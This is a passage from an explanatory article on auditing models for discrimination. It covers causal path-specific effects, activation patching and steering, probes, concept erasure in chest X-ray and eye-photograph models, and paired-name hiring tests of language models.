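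Nabi and Shpitser build a fair model by choosing the one that best fits the data among those that keep the forbidden effect within set limits. They tried this on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had been scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. For illustration, they allowed race to influence predictions through prior convictions and forbade its direct effect. In an ordinary model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black while keeping their convictions the same multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Limiting this multiplier to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced the model's accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while removing race from the model reduced it to 64.0%.

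They also estimated the direct effect of race on the COMPAS scores themselves, found an odds ratio of 2.1, and concluded that the tool was probably "severely discriminatory". They didn't have the tool or all of its inputs, but they knew that it did not use race. If the estimate is right, this "direct" effect must run through inputs missing from their diagram. An effect is direct only relative to the mediators an auditor has listed, so a large direct effect in a model with no race field suggests an unlisted proxy.

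The effects of some paths usually cannot be separated. Suppose that living in the North makes it easier to find steady work. A regulator might accept the route from group through district and income to the credit limit, but forbid the bank to use district itself. To measure only the accepted route, an auditor would have to treat the same person as living in the North when working out their income and in the South when applying the district rule. Pearl shows that such effects generally cannot be computed from data, even when every relevant variable is observed. They can be computed in simple cases like this one, where the contributions of income and district to the credit limit add together.

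When hidden common causes prevent an estimate, Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the missing factor, calculating bounds, or limiting the effect of a wider set of paths whose effect can be estimated. The last option protects people only if all the paths in the set affect the decision in the same direction. Nabi and Shpitser reject deleting arrows from the diagram until the calculation works, which they call "redefining success".

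*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) extends the method to a series of decisions. Its example is a child-abuse hotline whose staff decide which families a caseworker should visit. Race should not directly affect that choice, though an effect through facts that predict abuse might be acceptable. The hotline's decision also should not be a route by which race affects whether a family loses a child. People must decide which effects are acceptable before using the method, and *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), which builds on it, also makes the answer depend on the domain.

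### Proxy variables and resolving variables

Judging every path separately is tedious. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) labels variables instead. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory, such as department choice at Berkeley. A proxy variable is one that the attribute influences and that people think should not affect the decision. A sceptic treats every path from the attribute to the decision as suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it, while a more lenient observer accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy.

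The causal diagram doesn't determine whether a variable is a proxy or a resolving variable. "Sex → department → admission" has the same shape as "group → district → approval", and the same formulas apply to both. Under the bank's plain rule, the total effect of group on approval is 0.6, all of it through district. The rule is acceptable if district is a resolving variable and discriminatory if it is a proxy.

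Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even when people agree on the labels, records alone cannot in general show whether an unresolved path exists. Different causal diagrams can produce the same records, and the path may exist in only one of them.

Their test for proxy discrimination sets the proxy P to a chosen value for everyone and checks whether the distribution of predictions R changes. A model passes if, for every pair of values p and p′,

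P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)),

where "do" means setting the variable instead of merely observing it. This avoids changing anyone's race or sex. An auditor can apply the test to the bank by editing the district field.

Deleting a proxy is enough to pass only if the proxy does not influence the other inputs. Suppose living in the South lowers people's credit scores by 20 points. A model that uses only credit scores still responds to district. It would pass if it also received the district and added 20 points to every Southerner's score. Any other influence of group on credit scores would remain, which the lenient view permits.

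The plain rule fails the test, because it approves everyone if we set all districts to North and nobody if we set them to South. The masked rule passes, because it approves 50% of applicants either way. It approves those with high interest if we set all districts to North and those with low interest if we set them to South, so each applicant's decision still depends on their district.

### Why averages must be broken down

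Mediation analysis has the same weakness when it reports only averages. Assume again that group influences where people live but not their interest in a loan, and that nothing else influences both group and district. The table shows how changing an applicant's group from Green to Blue affects the chance of approval.

| Applicants | Plain rule | Masked rule |
|---|---|---|
| High interest | +0.6 | +0.6 |
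| Low interest | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Everyone | +0.6 | 0 |

Neither rule uses the applicant's group, so the direct effect is zero and all of the effect in each row runs through district. Under the masked rule, being Blue helps applicants with high interest exactly as much as it harms those with low interest. An auditor who reported only the average indirect effect would conclude that district transmitted no influence.

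Breaking the average down by interest exposes the rule, but gains and losses can still cancel within the smaller groups. Among high-interest applicants whose group changes from Green to Blue, 60% gain a loan and nobody loses one if a single fixed factor determines where each person would live in either group. If changing group means drawing a new district at random, 64% gain a loan and 4% lose one. The average effect is +0.6 in both cases. An auditor can calculate this average without knowing which causal model is right, but it hides the 4% who lose a loan under the second model. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) therefore defines path-specific effects for each person, as the difference between two decisions that the person might have received.

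The second half of the path, from mediator to decision, is easier to examine person by person. An auditor who can run the model can switch each applicant's district, keep their other inputs the same, and count how many decisions change in each direction. Under the masked rule, half of the decisions change from refusal to approval and the other half from approval to refusal. The auditor doesn't have to guess which subgroup to examine, but must know that district is the mediator.

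### Setting the mediators inside a neural network

A neural network may combine thousands of inputs into a proxy for a trait, leaving no single field to change. The mediators are then activations, which a researcher with access to the internals can set directly. The researcher can also rerun the same input with and without a change. Pearl described why this is impossible in medicine, where nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. No hidden common cause can confound the comparison, because the researcher controls the whole computation.

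Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues introduced this approach to the study of language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They worked mainly with GPT-2, a 2019 model now of historical interest, but researchers still use versions of the technique, called activation patching. GPT-2 continued the prompt "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1%. They measured bias as the ratio of "he" to "she", which was 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

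To find the indirect effect through one neuron, which is a single activation, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on the sentence about the man and record the neuron's value.
2. Run the model on the sentence about the nurse, but overwrite the neuron with the recorded value.
3. Measure how far the ratio of "he" to "she" moves from 0.14.

For the direct effect, they gave the model the sentence about the man and held the neuron at its value from the sentence about the nurse. They repeated the procedure for 169 professions in 17 sentence templates.

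Changing a small fraction of the neurons could reproduce the effect of changing all of them. Most of these neurons were in the earliest layers, where the model represents individual words. The researchers also studied attention heads, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. For this they used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing them all, and the most important heads were in the middle layers. An untrained copy of the model with random parameters showed almost no effect, so the bias came from training.

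The total effect of 93 measures more than bias, because any competent model should expect "he" after "the man". If GPT-2 had given "he" and "she" equal chances after "the nurse" and had treated "the man" as before, the total effect would still have been 13.1/1 − 1, or about 12. Some of the gender information in the neurons that the method identifies is legitimate.

Patching also starts from the text. It can trace the path from a word such as "nurse" to the model's answer, but not how a person's sex influenced their occupation or how their race influenced their address. An auditor needs evidence from outside the model for those earlier steps.

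### A direction for expertise

More recent models often show little bias in their answers. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for bias at an intermediate point, in the model's representation of how competent a person is. They studied Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, whose parameters are public.

They wrote one set of sentences typical of an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another typical of a novice, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They recorded the activations that each set produced in a middle layer and subtracted the novice average from the expert average. The result, e, is a list of numbers that defines a direction in the space of possible activations. A model's expertise score for a prompt measures how far its activations h point that way:

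score = h · e / ‖e‖,

where ‖e‖ is the length of e. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, they added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was running, which researchers call steering:

new activations = h + αe.

A positive α should make the model treat the person as more expert, and a negative α as less.

The first task used 100 work-related questions for each of 20 occupations. Steering towards expertise made the models' answers harder to read, and steering away from it made them easier to read, as measured by a combination of two standard readability formulas. In nearly every occupation, the expertise score was higher when users said they worked in the field they were asking about than when they named an unrelated job.

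In the second task, the models read 111 résumés for an IT position and answered yes or no on whether to hire the candidate. Each résumé appeared under names suggesting a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. Steering changed the share of candidates hired.

| Model | Steered away from expertise | Unsteered | Steered towards expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
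| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Fuentes and Mueller also built a hiring-specific direction from résumés that did or did not match the advertised job. Steering against it cut Llama-3-8B's hiring rate to 2.7%, but affected the two Gemma models less than steering against the general direction did.

The results for Llama-3-8B are hard to interpret. Steering it towards expertise raised its hiring rate slightly, yet without steering, the candidates it rejected had higher expertise scores than those it hired. Directions for collaboration and adaptability also changed its decisions, and most of the work-related directions the researchers tried were similar to one another. The "expertise" direction may therefore represent a more general favourable impression of a candidate.

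To look for bias, Fuentes and Mueller added the user's gender, race or income level to the work-related questions. This changed the expertise score, and the effects differed between models. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to users who said they were white or Black than to those who said they were Hispanic or Asian. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users. The readability of the answers hardly varied with race or gender, but it did vary with income, so the income bias was also visible in the output. Stating a relevant occupation narrowed most of the gaps in the expertise score, though often not in Gemma-2-9B.

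They conclude that behavioural tests can underestimate bias, because demographic facts alter a representation that can change what the model does. In the main text they extend this conclusion to hiring, where they found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups. The results in their appendix do not support this, because they found no significant differences in expertise scores between those groups either. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the average score ranged only from 34.91 for white women to 35.07 for white men.

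### Does an internal difference count as reliance?

The argument combines two findings, that demographic facts move the expertise score and that moving the activations in that direction changes the output. Together they do not show that demographic facts change the output through the score. The researchers chose the steering strengths, mostly 5 times e in either direction, by weighing the change in readability against how unnatural the text became, not by matching the shift that a demographic fact produces. If that shift is much smaller and never alters an answer, the model has a representation that could carry bias into its decisions but does not do so on those inputs.

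An internal difference counts as proxy use only if the step also changes the decision. But an equal average in the output does not rule out reliance, because a name could help some candidates and harm others, as in the masked rule. A second route inside the model could also cancel the first, and Datta and colleagues' definition would still flag the step in that case.

The output measure may also be too crude. A yes/no answer hides any change in the model's score that doesn't cross the threshold. If a model hires everyone who scores above 50 and a name shifts the score by 1, the name changes the decision only for candidates within a point of the threshold. A million résumés might include thousands of these candidates, while a sample of 111 might include none. With 111 résumés per group, the 95% confidence interval for Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate extends about nine percentage points either side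 of the estimate, so a moderate gap could have gone unnoticed. Each résumé appeared under every kind of name, so counting the résumés whose answer changed would be a more sensitive test. Measuring the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" would be more sensitive still. Readability is a crude measure too, because two answers can be equally hard to read even if one is less thorough or more condescending.

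The missing experiment could be adapted from Vig and colleagues' procedure. A researcher would run a résumé under two names and record the expertise score each time, then run it again under the first name, adjusting the activations along e until the score matches the one recorded under the second. The resulting change in the model's preference for "yes" is the indirect effect of the name through the expertise direction, measured for the shift in score that the name change actually causes. Changing the name while holding the score fixed gives the name's effect through every other route. If the first effect is zero for every résumé and the second is not, the model is relying on the name, but not through its representation of expertise.

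## A trait that is encoded in a model and a trait that is used

A model *encodes* a trait if someone can read the trait from the model's activations, and it *uses* the trait if that information changes its decisions. Proxy use, as Datta and colleagues define it, requires both. A name on a résumé, for example, can shift a model's internal representation of a candidate without changing the model's answer. Researchers can study this difference closely in medical imaging, because public X-ray collections include each patient's age, sex, race and diagnoses.

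### Reading a trait with a probe

Researchers test whether a model encodes a trait by training a small classifier, or probe, on its activations. The simplest kind is linear:

probability of the trait = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on examples with a recorded trait, and save the activations at one layer.
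2. Leave the model unchanged and adjust w and b until the probe's answers match the recorded traits as closely as possible.
3. Score the probe on people it has not seen.

Probes are usually judged by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random person with the trait than to a random person without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

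Suppose the bank replaces its two rules with a neural network that receives each applicant's district and interest, and approves everyone with high interest. If the first layer passes on both inputs, a probe on that layer can predict an applicant's group from their district with an AUC of 0.8. But the network's decisions don't depend on district, and interest carries no information about group.

A high score may not even show that the model has organized its activations around the trait, because a flexible probe can learn to work out the trait itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on two tasks. The first was to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the second, the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech labels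 at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the first task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
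| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes predicted parts of speech equally well, but the large one could learn almost any labelling. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A probe trained on medical data can similarly learn to recognize individual patients, so researchers keep all of a patient's scans in either the training set or the test set.

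A control for a probe is useful only if it removes the relationship being tested and keeps the others that could explain the probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from activations at different points in a chain of thought. Success rates differ by position, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position in the chain. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

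Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one. Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the trait can be read from the activations.

### Race in chest X-rays

Neural networks can be trained to predict a patient's self-reported race from medical scans, which radiologists had generally assumed nobody could do. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 for chest X-rays, even on scans from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The AUCs were 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

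The researchers could not find out how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks still did well when the researchers filtered the images until the radiologists on the team could not recognize them as X-rays. In most cases, one ninth of an image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image.

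These networks were trained to predict race, so their success shows that X-rays contain information about race but not whether diagnostic models use it. Gichoya and colleagues also inferred that diagnostic models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognize race, because earlier studies had found that such models performed differently across racial groups.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined this inference in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They took a network they had trained to detect disease, froze everything except its final layer, and trained a new final layer to predict race. They did the same with three other networks, including one trained only on everyday photographs and one with random parameters. The table gives the AUC for telling each racial group from the others in 127,118 scans.

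| What the network had learned before | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random parameters) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained only on photographs cannot have learned to diagnose by race, but race was as easy to predict from its activations as from those of the disease models. Much of the information about race in an image remains in a network's activations, however the network processes the image.

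A model can encode race without using it. Suppose a network reduces each scan to two numbers, x₁ and x₂, that independently follow the same normal distribution. Its disease score is x₁ + x₂, and race depends only on x₁ − x₂. A new layer, called a probe, can predict race perfectly from the two numbers, but the disease score contains no information about race. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test that catches every true case but produces an unknown number of false positives.

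They also tested in other ways whether the model used race. When they trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together, it detected disease about as well as before, so explicit information about race had not helped. They then plotted the main directions in which the disease model's activations varied, and saw no pattern by race along the direction that separated sick patients from healthy ones. They found no strong evidence that the model used race, but they judged the plots by eye and warned that this could miss weak links. Statistical tests did find some association between race and the model's outputs, and a firmer answer about whether the model used race requires changing the activations.

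### Erasing a trait

*Erasure* experiments remove a trait from a classifier's activations to test whether the classifier needs it. If it does, its accuracy should fall, so unchanged accuracy suggests that it doesn't. These experiments need a way to remove the trait and little else.

The simplest method starts with the difference between the two groups' average activations, d = μ₁ − μ₀, and removes each person's component in that direction:

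h′ = h − d (d · h) / (d · d).

The two groups then have the same average activations. *LEACE* (2023) proves that equal averages are necessary and sufficient for linear erasure, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess. Equal averages are sufficient because the average of a linear score over a group equals the score of the group's average activations. If the groups have equal averages, their average scores are equal too, and any variation around that value only adds error.

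A model can still encode a trait after the direction that a probe uses to read it is removed. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a model that stores a yes/no fact y twice, as (y, y), and a probe that reads only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy. The mean-difference method instead removes the direction of the difference between the group averages, which is (1, 1) here, so it removes both copies.

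The method called LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalizes the averages with the smallest possible change:

1. Transform the activations so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, which is called whitening.
2. Remove the direction that correlates with the trait.
3. Reverse the transformation.

As a formula,

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]),

where W is the whitening step, P picks out the direction to remove, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and E[X] is the overall average.

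For a yes/no trait, LEACE and the mean-difference method both shift each person's activations along the line between the two groups' averages, but by different amounts. Suppose the averages differ by 1 on each of two uncorrelated activations, with variances of 1 and 4. One person is average on the first activation and 2 above average on the second. The mean-difference method subtracts 1 from both of that person's activations. LEACE subtracts only 0.4 from each, because it gives less weight to the activation with the higher variance. The mean squared change across everyone is 1.6 with LEACE and 2.5 with the mean-difference method.

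### Readable traits that classifiers hardly need

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (June 2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues applied this reasoning to six foundation models, which are large networks that developers train once on a broad collection of data and that others then adapt to particular tasks. They passed 230,697 chest X-rays from 60,518 patients of a Boston hospital through the models. They considered 24 attributes (age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 diagnoses) and ten findings that a radiologist might report, such as fluid around the lungs.

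For each combination of attribute, finding and model, the researchers trained a linear classifier to detect the finding from the model's activations. They then used a regression to predict the activations from the attribute and subtracted the prediction. For a yes/no attribute, this makes the two groups' average activations equal. Finally, they trained a new classifier on what remained and recorded how much lower its AUC was than the first classifier's.

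| Attribute | AUC for reading the attribute | Average loss after erasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read, but erasing it made almost no difference. Race ranked 14th of the 24 attributes by the loss that erasing it caused. Heart failure was harder to read than either, but erasing it caused the largest loss.

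The best predictor of the loss was the odds ratio between attribute and finding. This is the odds of the finding among patients with the attribute divided by the odds among patients without it. The size of its logarithm explained 50.6% of the variation in losses. Among the yes/no attributes, an attribute's readability explained only another 0.6 percentage points. The ranking of attributes was nearly the same in all six models, although some were trained on X-rays and others on ordinary photographs.

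Differences in accuracy between groups did not follow the losses from erasing traits. For each finding, Kim and colleagues compared the AUC among white, Black, Asian and other patients. The gap between the best and worst group averaged 0.069 across nine models, at least 30 times the loss from erasing race. In the six main models, erasing race changed the gap from 0.071 to 0.070, while erasing heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, widened it to 0.079. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to differences between groups in how common the findings are and how they appear. Some of the gap is noise, since the highest of four estimates will exceed the lowest even if no group is systematically worse off. Averaged over findings, the four groups' AUCs were between 0.752 and 0.767.

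Erasure can still narrow other gaps. *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from the activations of three foundation models. This reduced the differences between age groups in how often a classifier called sick patients healthy. That error rate depends on a fixed cut-off, whereas AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so shifting one group's scores can affect the two measures differently.

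AUC is also limited as evidence of use because two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree about many patients. A loss of 0.0015 in AUC means that race added little accuracy, but race could still have changed many diagnoses. Counting the predictions that change, as Adler and colleagues suggested for inaccurate models, would measure this more directly.

### Shortcut or biology

Erasing a trait may lower a model's accuracy even if the model does not use that trait as a proxy. Glaucoma, an eye disease, becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Ritvij Sharma's *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) describes two explanations for a loss of accuracy after erasing age from a glaucoma classifier. The classifier may be using a *shortcut*, treating older-looking eyes as diseased because the older patients in its training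 data more often had glaucoma. It would then flag healthy older people. The other explanation is an *overlap*, in which the signs of glaucoma resemble the signs of age, so erasing age also erases evidence of the disease.

The explanations make different predictions for a group of patients in which age says nothing about the diagnosis. A shortcut is worthless there, so erasing age should cost nothing, whereas an overlap should still produce a loss. Sharma's test works as follows:

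1. Pair each diseased patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years.
2. Train a classifier on these pairs, erase age and sex, train it again, and record the loss.
3. Randomly reassign the recorded ages and sexes among the patients, erase the directions that result, and record that loss too.
4. Subtract the average shuffled loss from the real one, and repeat the whole procedure with 20 different sets of pairs.

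The shuffled control matters because removing any two directions can reduce accuracy. In one early layer of a chest X-ray model, erasing age and sex from matched patients reduced accuracy by 0.023, but erasing shuffled ages and sexes reduced it by 0.024, so the first drop is not evidence of an overlap.

In Sharma's tests before matching, erasing age and sex reduced accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and disease. The largest losses were on PAPILA, a collection of 420 eye photographs in which the healthy people are younger than the patients. Accuracy there fell by 0.032, 0.057 and 0.090 in three models. After Sharma matched 79 pairs on age, none of the three showed a detectable loss. The classifiers could still detect glaucoma in the matched eyes, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80.

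In a larger collection of eye photographs and in X-rays showing enlarged hearts, matching on age alone left a loss of up to 0.008 beyond the shuffled control. Anyone who matched only on age would have attributed this loss to biology, but it disappeared when Sharma also matched on sex. As in the study by Kim and colleagues, how well a trait could be read from a model was a poor guide to how much the model used it. On PAPILA, the model with the largest loss encoded less information about age than the model with the second largest.

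### Checking the test against known answers

Sharma also built cases with a right answer known in advance. One exaggerated the link between age and disease by choosing younger healthy people for comparison, which widened the age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years. In one model, the ordinary loss nearly doubled, from 0.030 to 0.058, but the matched result hardly changed.

To plant an overlap, Sharma shifted the activations of diseased patients in the direction of greater age. With a shift of half a standard deviation, the test found an excess loss of 0.024 in the chest X-rays and 0.007 in the eye photographs, each time in all ten sets of pairs. When Sharma planted a pure shortcut instead, the test wrongly reported an overlap in three of six trials in one of two models, with a loss of up to 0.005. Sharma therefore treats 0.005 as the smallest effect the test can resolve. No real result exceeded that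 threshold after full matching, and Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all 12 losses.

The planted overlaps make this conclusion less secure for the eye photographs than for the chest images. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation raised the ordinary loss in the eye photographs from 0.022 to 0.081, but the matched test measured a loss of only 0.004, below its limit, because the classifier had rebuilt most of the erased signal from other activations. A real overlap of that size could therefore be mistaken for a shortcut. PAPILA is the hardest case to judge because it had too few pairs to match on sex and Sharma ran no planted cases on it.

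### When erasure removes the disease as well

A loss can also arise without either a shortcut or an overlap. Suppose 40% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have a disease, and a score averages 1 for sick people and 0 for healthy people at every age. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the score carries no information about age. But it averages 0.4 across all older patients and 0.1 across all younger ones. Erasing age has to remove this difference.

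The regression method subtracts 0.4 from every older patient's score and 0.1 from every younger patient's. A sick older patient now averages 0.6 and a healthy younger one −0.1, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Many comparisons pair a sick older patient with a healthy younger one, because most of the sick are older, so the AUC falls even though the score never depended on age.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove the general result. Let π₁ and π₀ be the rates of disease in the two groups, and m₁ and m₀ the average scores of sick and healthy people. If the score does not depend on group within each diagnosis, the difference between the groups' averages is

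(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀).

Ordinary erasure sets this to zero. When the disease rates differ, that requires either that m₁ = m₀, in which case the score no longer detects the disease, or that the trait remain readable among people with the same diagnosis.

He and colleagues therefore changed LEACE so that it equalizes the groups' averages separately within each diagnosis. They tested it on X-rays of patients with and without a collapsed lung, trying to hide whether each patient had a chest tube. The new version recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost, and hid the tube about as well among patients with the same diagnosis. Most of the original loss apparently came from deleting signs of the disease.

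This effect could also explain the results from Kim and colleagues. Heart failure was strongly associated with several findings and had the largest loss, which the effect would produce even if no classifier relied on heart failure. Kim and colleagues describe their measure as an association and do not claim that it shows a causal effect.

It also complicates the matched test. Matching makes the rates of disease equal, which removes both this kind of loss and any shortcut, so the test cannot separate the two. Sharma has other evidence that age mattered on PAPILA. Among healthy eyes, the classifiers' glaucoma scores rose with age, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.30. In one model, the ten healthy eyes with the highest scores came from people who were on average 15 years older than those with the lowest, yet an ophthalmologist's estimates of a standard sign of glaucoma did not differ between the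 two groups. The classifiers probably did rely on age, but nobody knows how much of the 0.090 that accounts for. Repeating the erasure within each diagnosis would help answer this.

### Training models to encode more or less

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) presents ShorT, a method that varies how strongly a network encodes a trait during training instead of erasing the trait. It checks whether the network's errors become more or less evenly spread across groups as the encoding changes.

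Researchers gave a network two outputs, one for disease and one for the patient's age. During training, each output sends corrections back to the shared layers. Amplifying the corrections from the age output makes those layers encode more information about age, and reversing them makes the layers encode less. They used 25 settings, trained five networks with each, and measured how much the error rates for detecting fluid around the lungs varied with age.

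In the original data, where sick patients were on average about three years older than the others, networks that encoded more information about age tended to be slightly less fair. The rank correlation between age encoding and unfairness was 0.22. It rose to 0.67 when patients were dropped to widen the age difference to 11.2 years, and there was no significant correlation when the age difference was removed.

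Networks can encode a trait equally well but differ in how much they use it. Brown and colleagues selected networks from which a probe could read age equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on the balanced data, compared with 47% in those trained on the biased data.

The method also found that a model for detecting enlarged hearts used race as a shortcut, with a correlation of 0.47. This is compatible with the small losses that Kim and colleagues report. They kept the foundation models fixed and trained only the last linear step, whereas Brown and colleagues trained the layers that formed the representation. Kim and colleagues also measured accuracy, while Brown and colleagues measured how evenly errors were distributed.

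A skin-disease model detected acne much less reliably in older patients, but varying the age encoding had no significant effect on this disparity (p = 0.07). The researchers conclude that something other than a shortcut caused the unfairness, though a p-value this close to the usual 0.05 cut-off is weak evidence that age encoding played no part.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found a similar pattern in a much larger set of models. In five combinations of diagnosis and trait, models that encoded the trait more strongly had larger differences in error rates between groups, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82. They read this as evidence of shortcuts but noted that a model may not use what it encodes. Their models differed in several training settings, so another feature of the training could have increased both the encoding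 and the differences in error rates. ShorT reduces that problem by changing the corrections for one trait. However, it requires the training data and the ability to train many networks, which an outside auditor rarely has. It would also miss cases where a model used the trait but error rates stayed equal between groups.

### Testing the model that makes the decisions

All these experiments train something new. The erasure studies by Kim and colleagues and by Sharma retrain the final classifier, so they measure what a new classifier would use. The model that a hospital or lender actually runs may use different information.

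Suppose race and income carry the same information about repayment in a lender's data, and the lender's model relies on race. An auditor erases race and trains a new classifier, which is just as accurate because it uses income instead. The auditor therefore misses the original model's reliance on race. The auditor can also make the opposite error, concluding that the model uses a trait when it doesn't, if the new classifier is trained on data in which the trait is more useful than it was in the original training data.

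Linear erasure also leaves information behind. In the earlier example of a group whose members are exactly the people for whom facts A and B differ, members and non-members have the same average on A and on B, so LEACE would change nothing, and a non-linear classifier could still identify every member. This also happens with real scans. After Kim and colleagues erased sex and race, a small neural network could still predict them with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91. In one of Sharma's eye models, a similar network predicted whether someone was over 60 with an AUC of 0.722 before LEACE and 0.721 after it.

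The linear disease classifiers in these studies could not use the information that remained after erasure, but a deployed network might. Kim and colleagues repeated part of their work with a non-linear form of erasure. Sex and race still mattered least of the five attributes they tried, with losses about a fifth as large as those for heart failure. This makes their ranking more credible, though it still concerns new classifiers and fixed foundation models.

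Developers often continue training a foundation model on their own data, which can change which traits it uses. When Sharma did this with PAPILA, the overall AUC stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between glaucoma scores and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. Someone who audited only the original model would have seen little more than half of the final correlation.

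An auditor can test whether a deployed model uses a trait by erasing the trait from the model's activations as it runs, without changing its parameters, and checking whether its decisions change. Jiang tested this approach on small networks that had learned to track simple patterns, such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones. In one network, deleting a single probe direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, which seemed to show that the network did not rely on the information. Jiang then deleted more directions until no linear probe could do better than guessing, and the network lost almost all its accuracy. In two pretrained networks, this fuller erasure reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

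Like Sharma's shuffled ages, the random deletions show how much damage comes from disturbing the network at all, since erasure can produce activations unlike any that occurred in training. The procedure is still linear, and it still removes anything that shares a direction with the trait. But it could be applied to a lender's own network, or to a direction for race in a language model that screens job applicants. The auditor would count how many decisions about applicants change after erasing race, and compare that with the number that change after erasing random directions.

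## Influences that a language model's stated reasoning leaves out

Erasing a trait from a model's activations requires access to them, which few outsiders have. But anyone who can send text to a language model can run a *paired-text test*. The auditor changes only one cue in a résumé or loan application, such as the applicant's name, and compares the model's decisions on the two versions. If the model writes out its reasoning, the auditor can also check whether it mentions the cue. An *unverbalized influence* is a feature that shifts a model's decisions but does not appear as a reason in its chain of thought.

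### Counting flipped decisions

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of job candidates who differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. Each model decided whether to call each candidate for a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, made the same decision for both candidates in 94% of pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it chose only the white-named candidate 953 times and only the Black-named candidate 443 times. Its interview rate was therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, higher for white-named candidates.

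McNemar's test checks whether flipped decisions lean one way more than chance would explain. If the name made no difference, a flip would be as likely to favour one candidate as the other. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the test calculates

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. Here it is 186.
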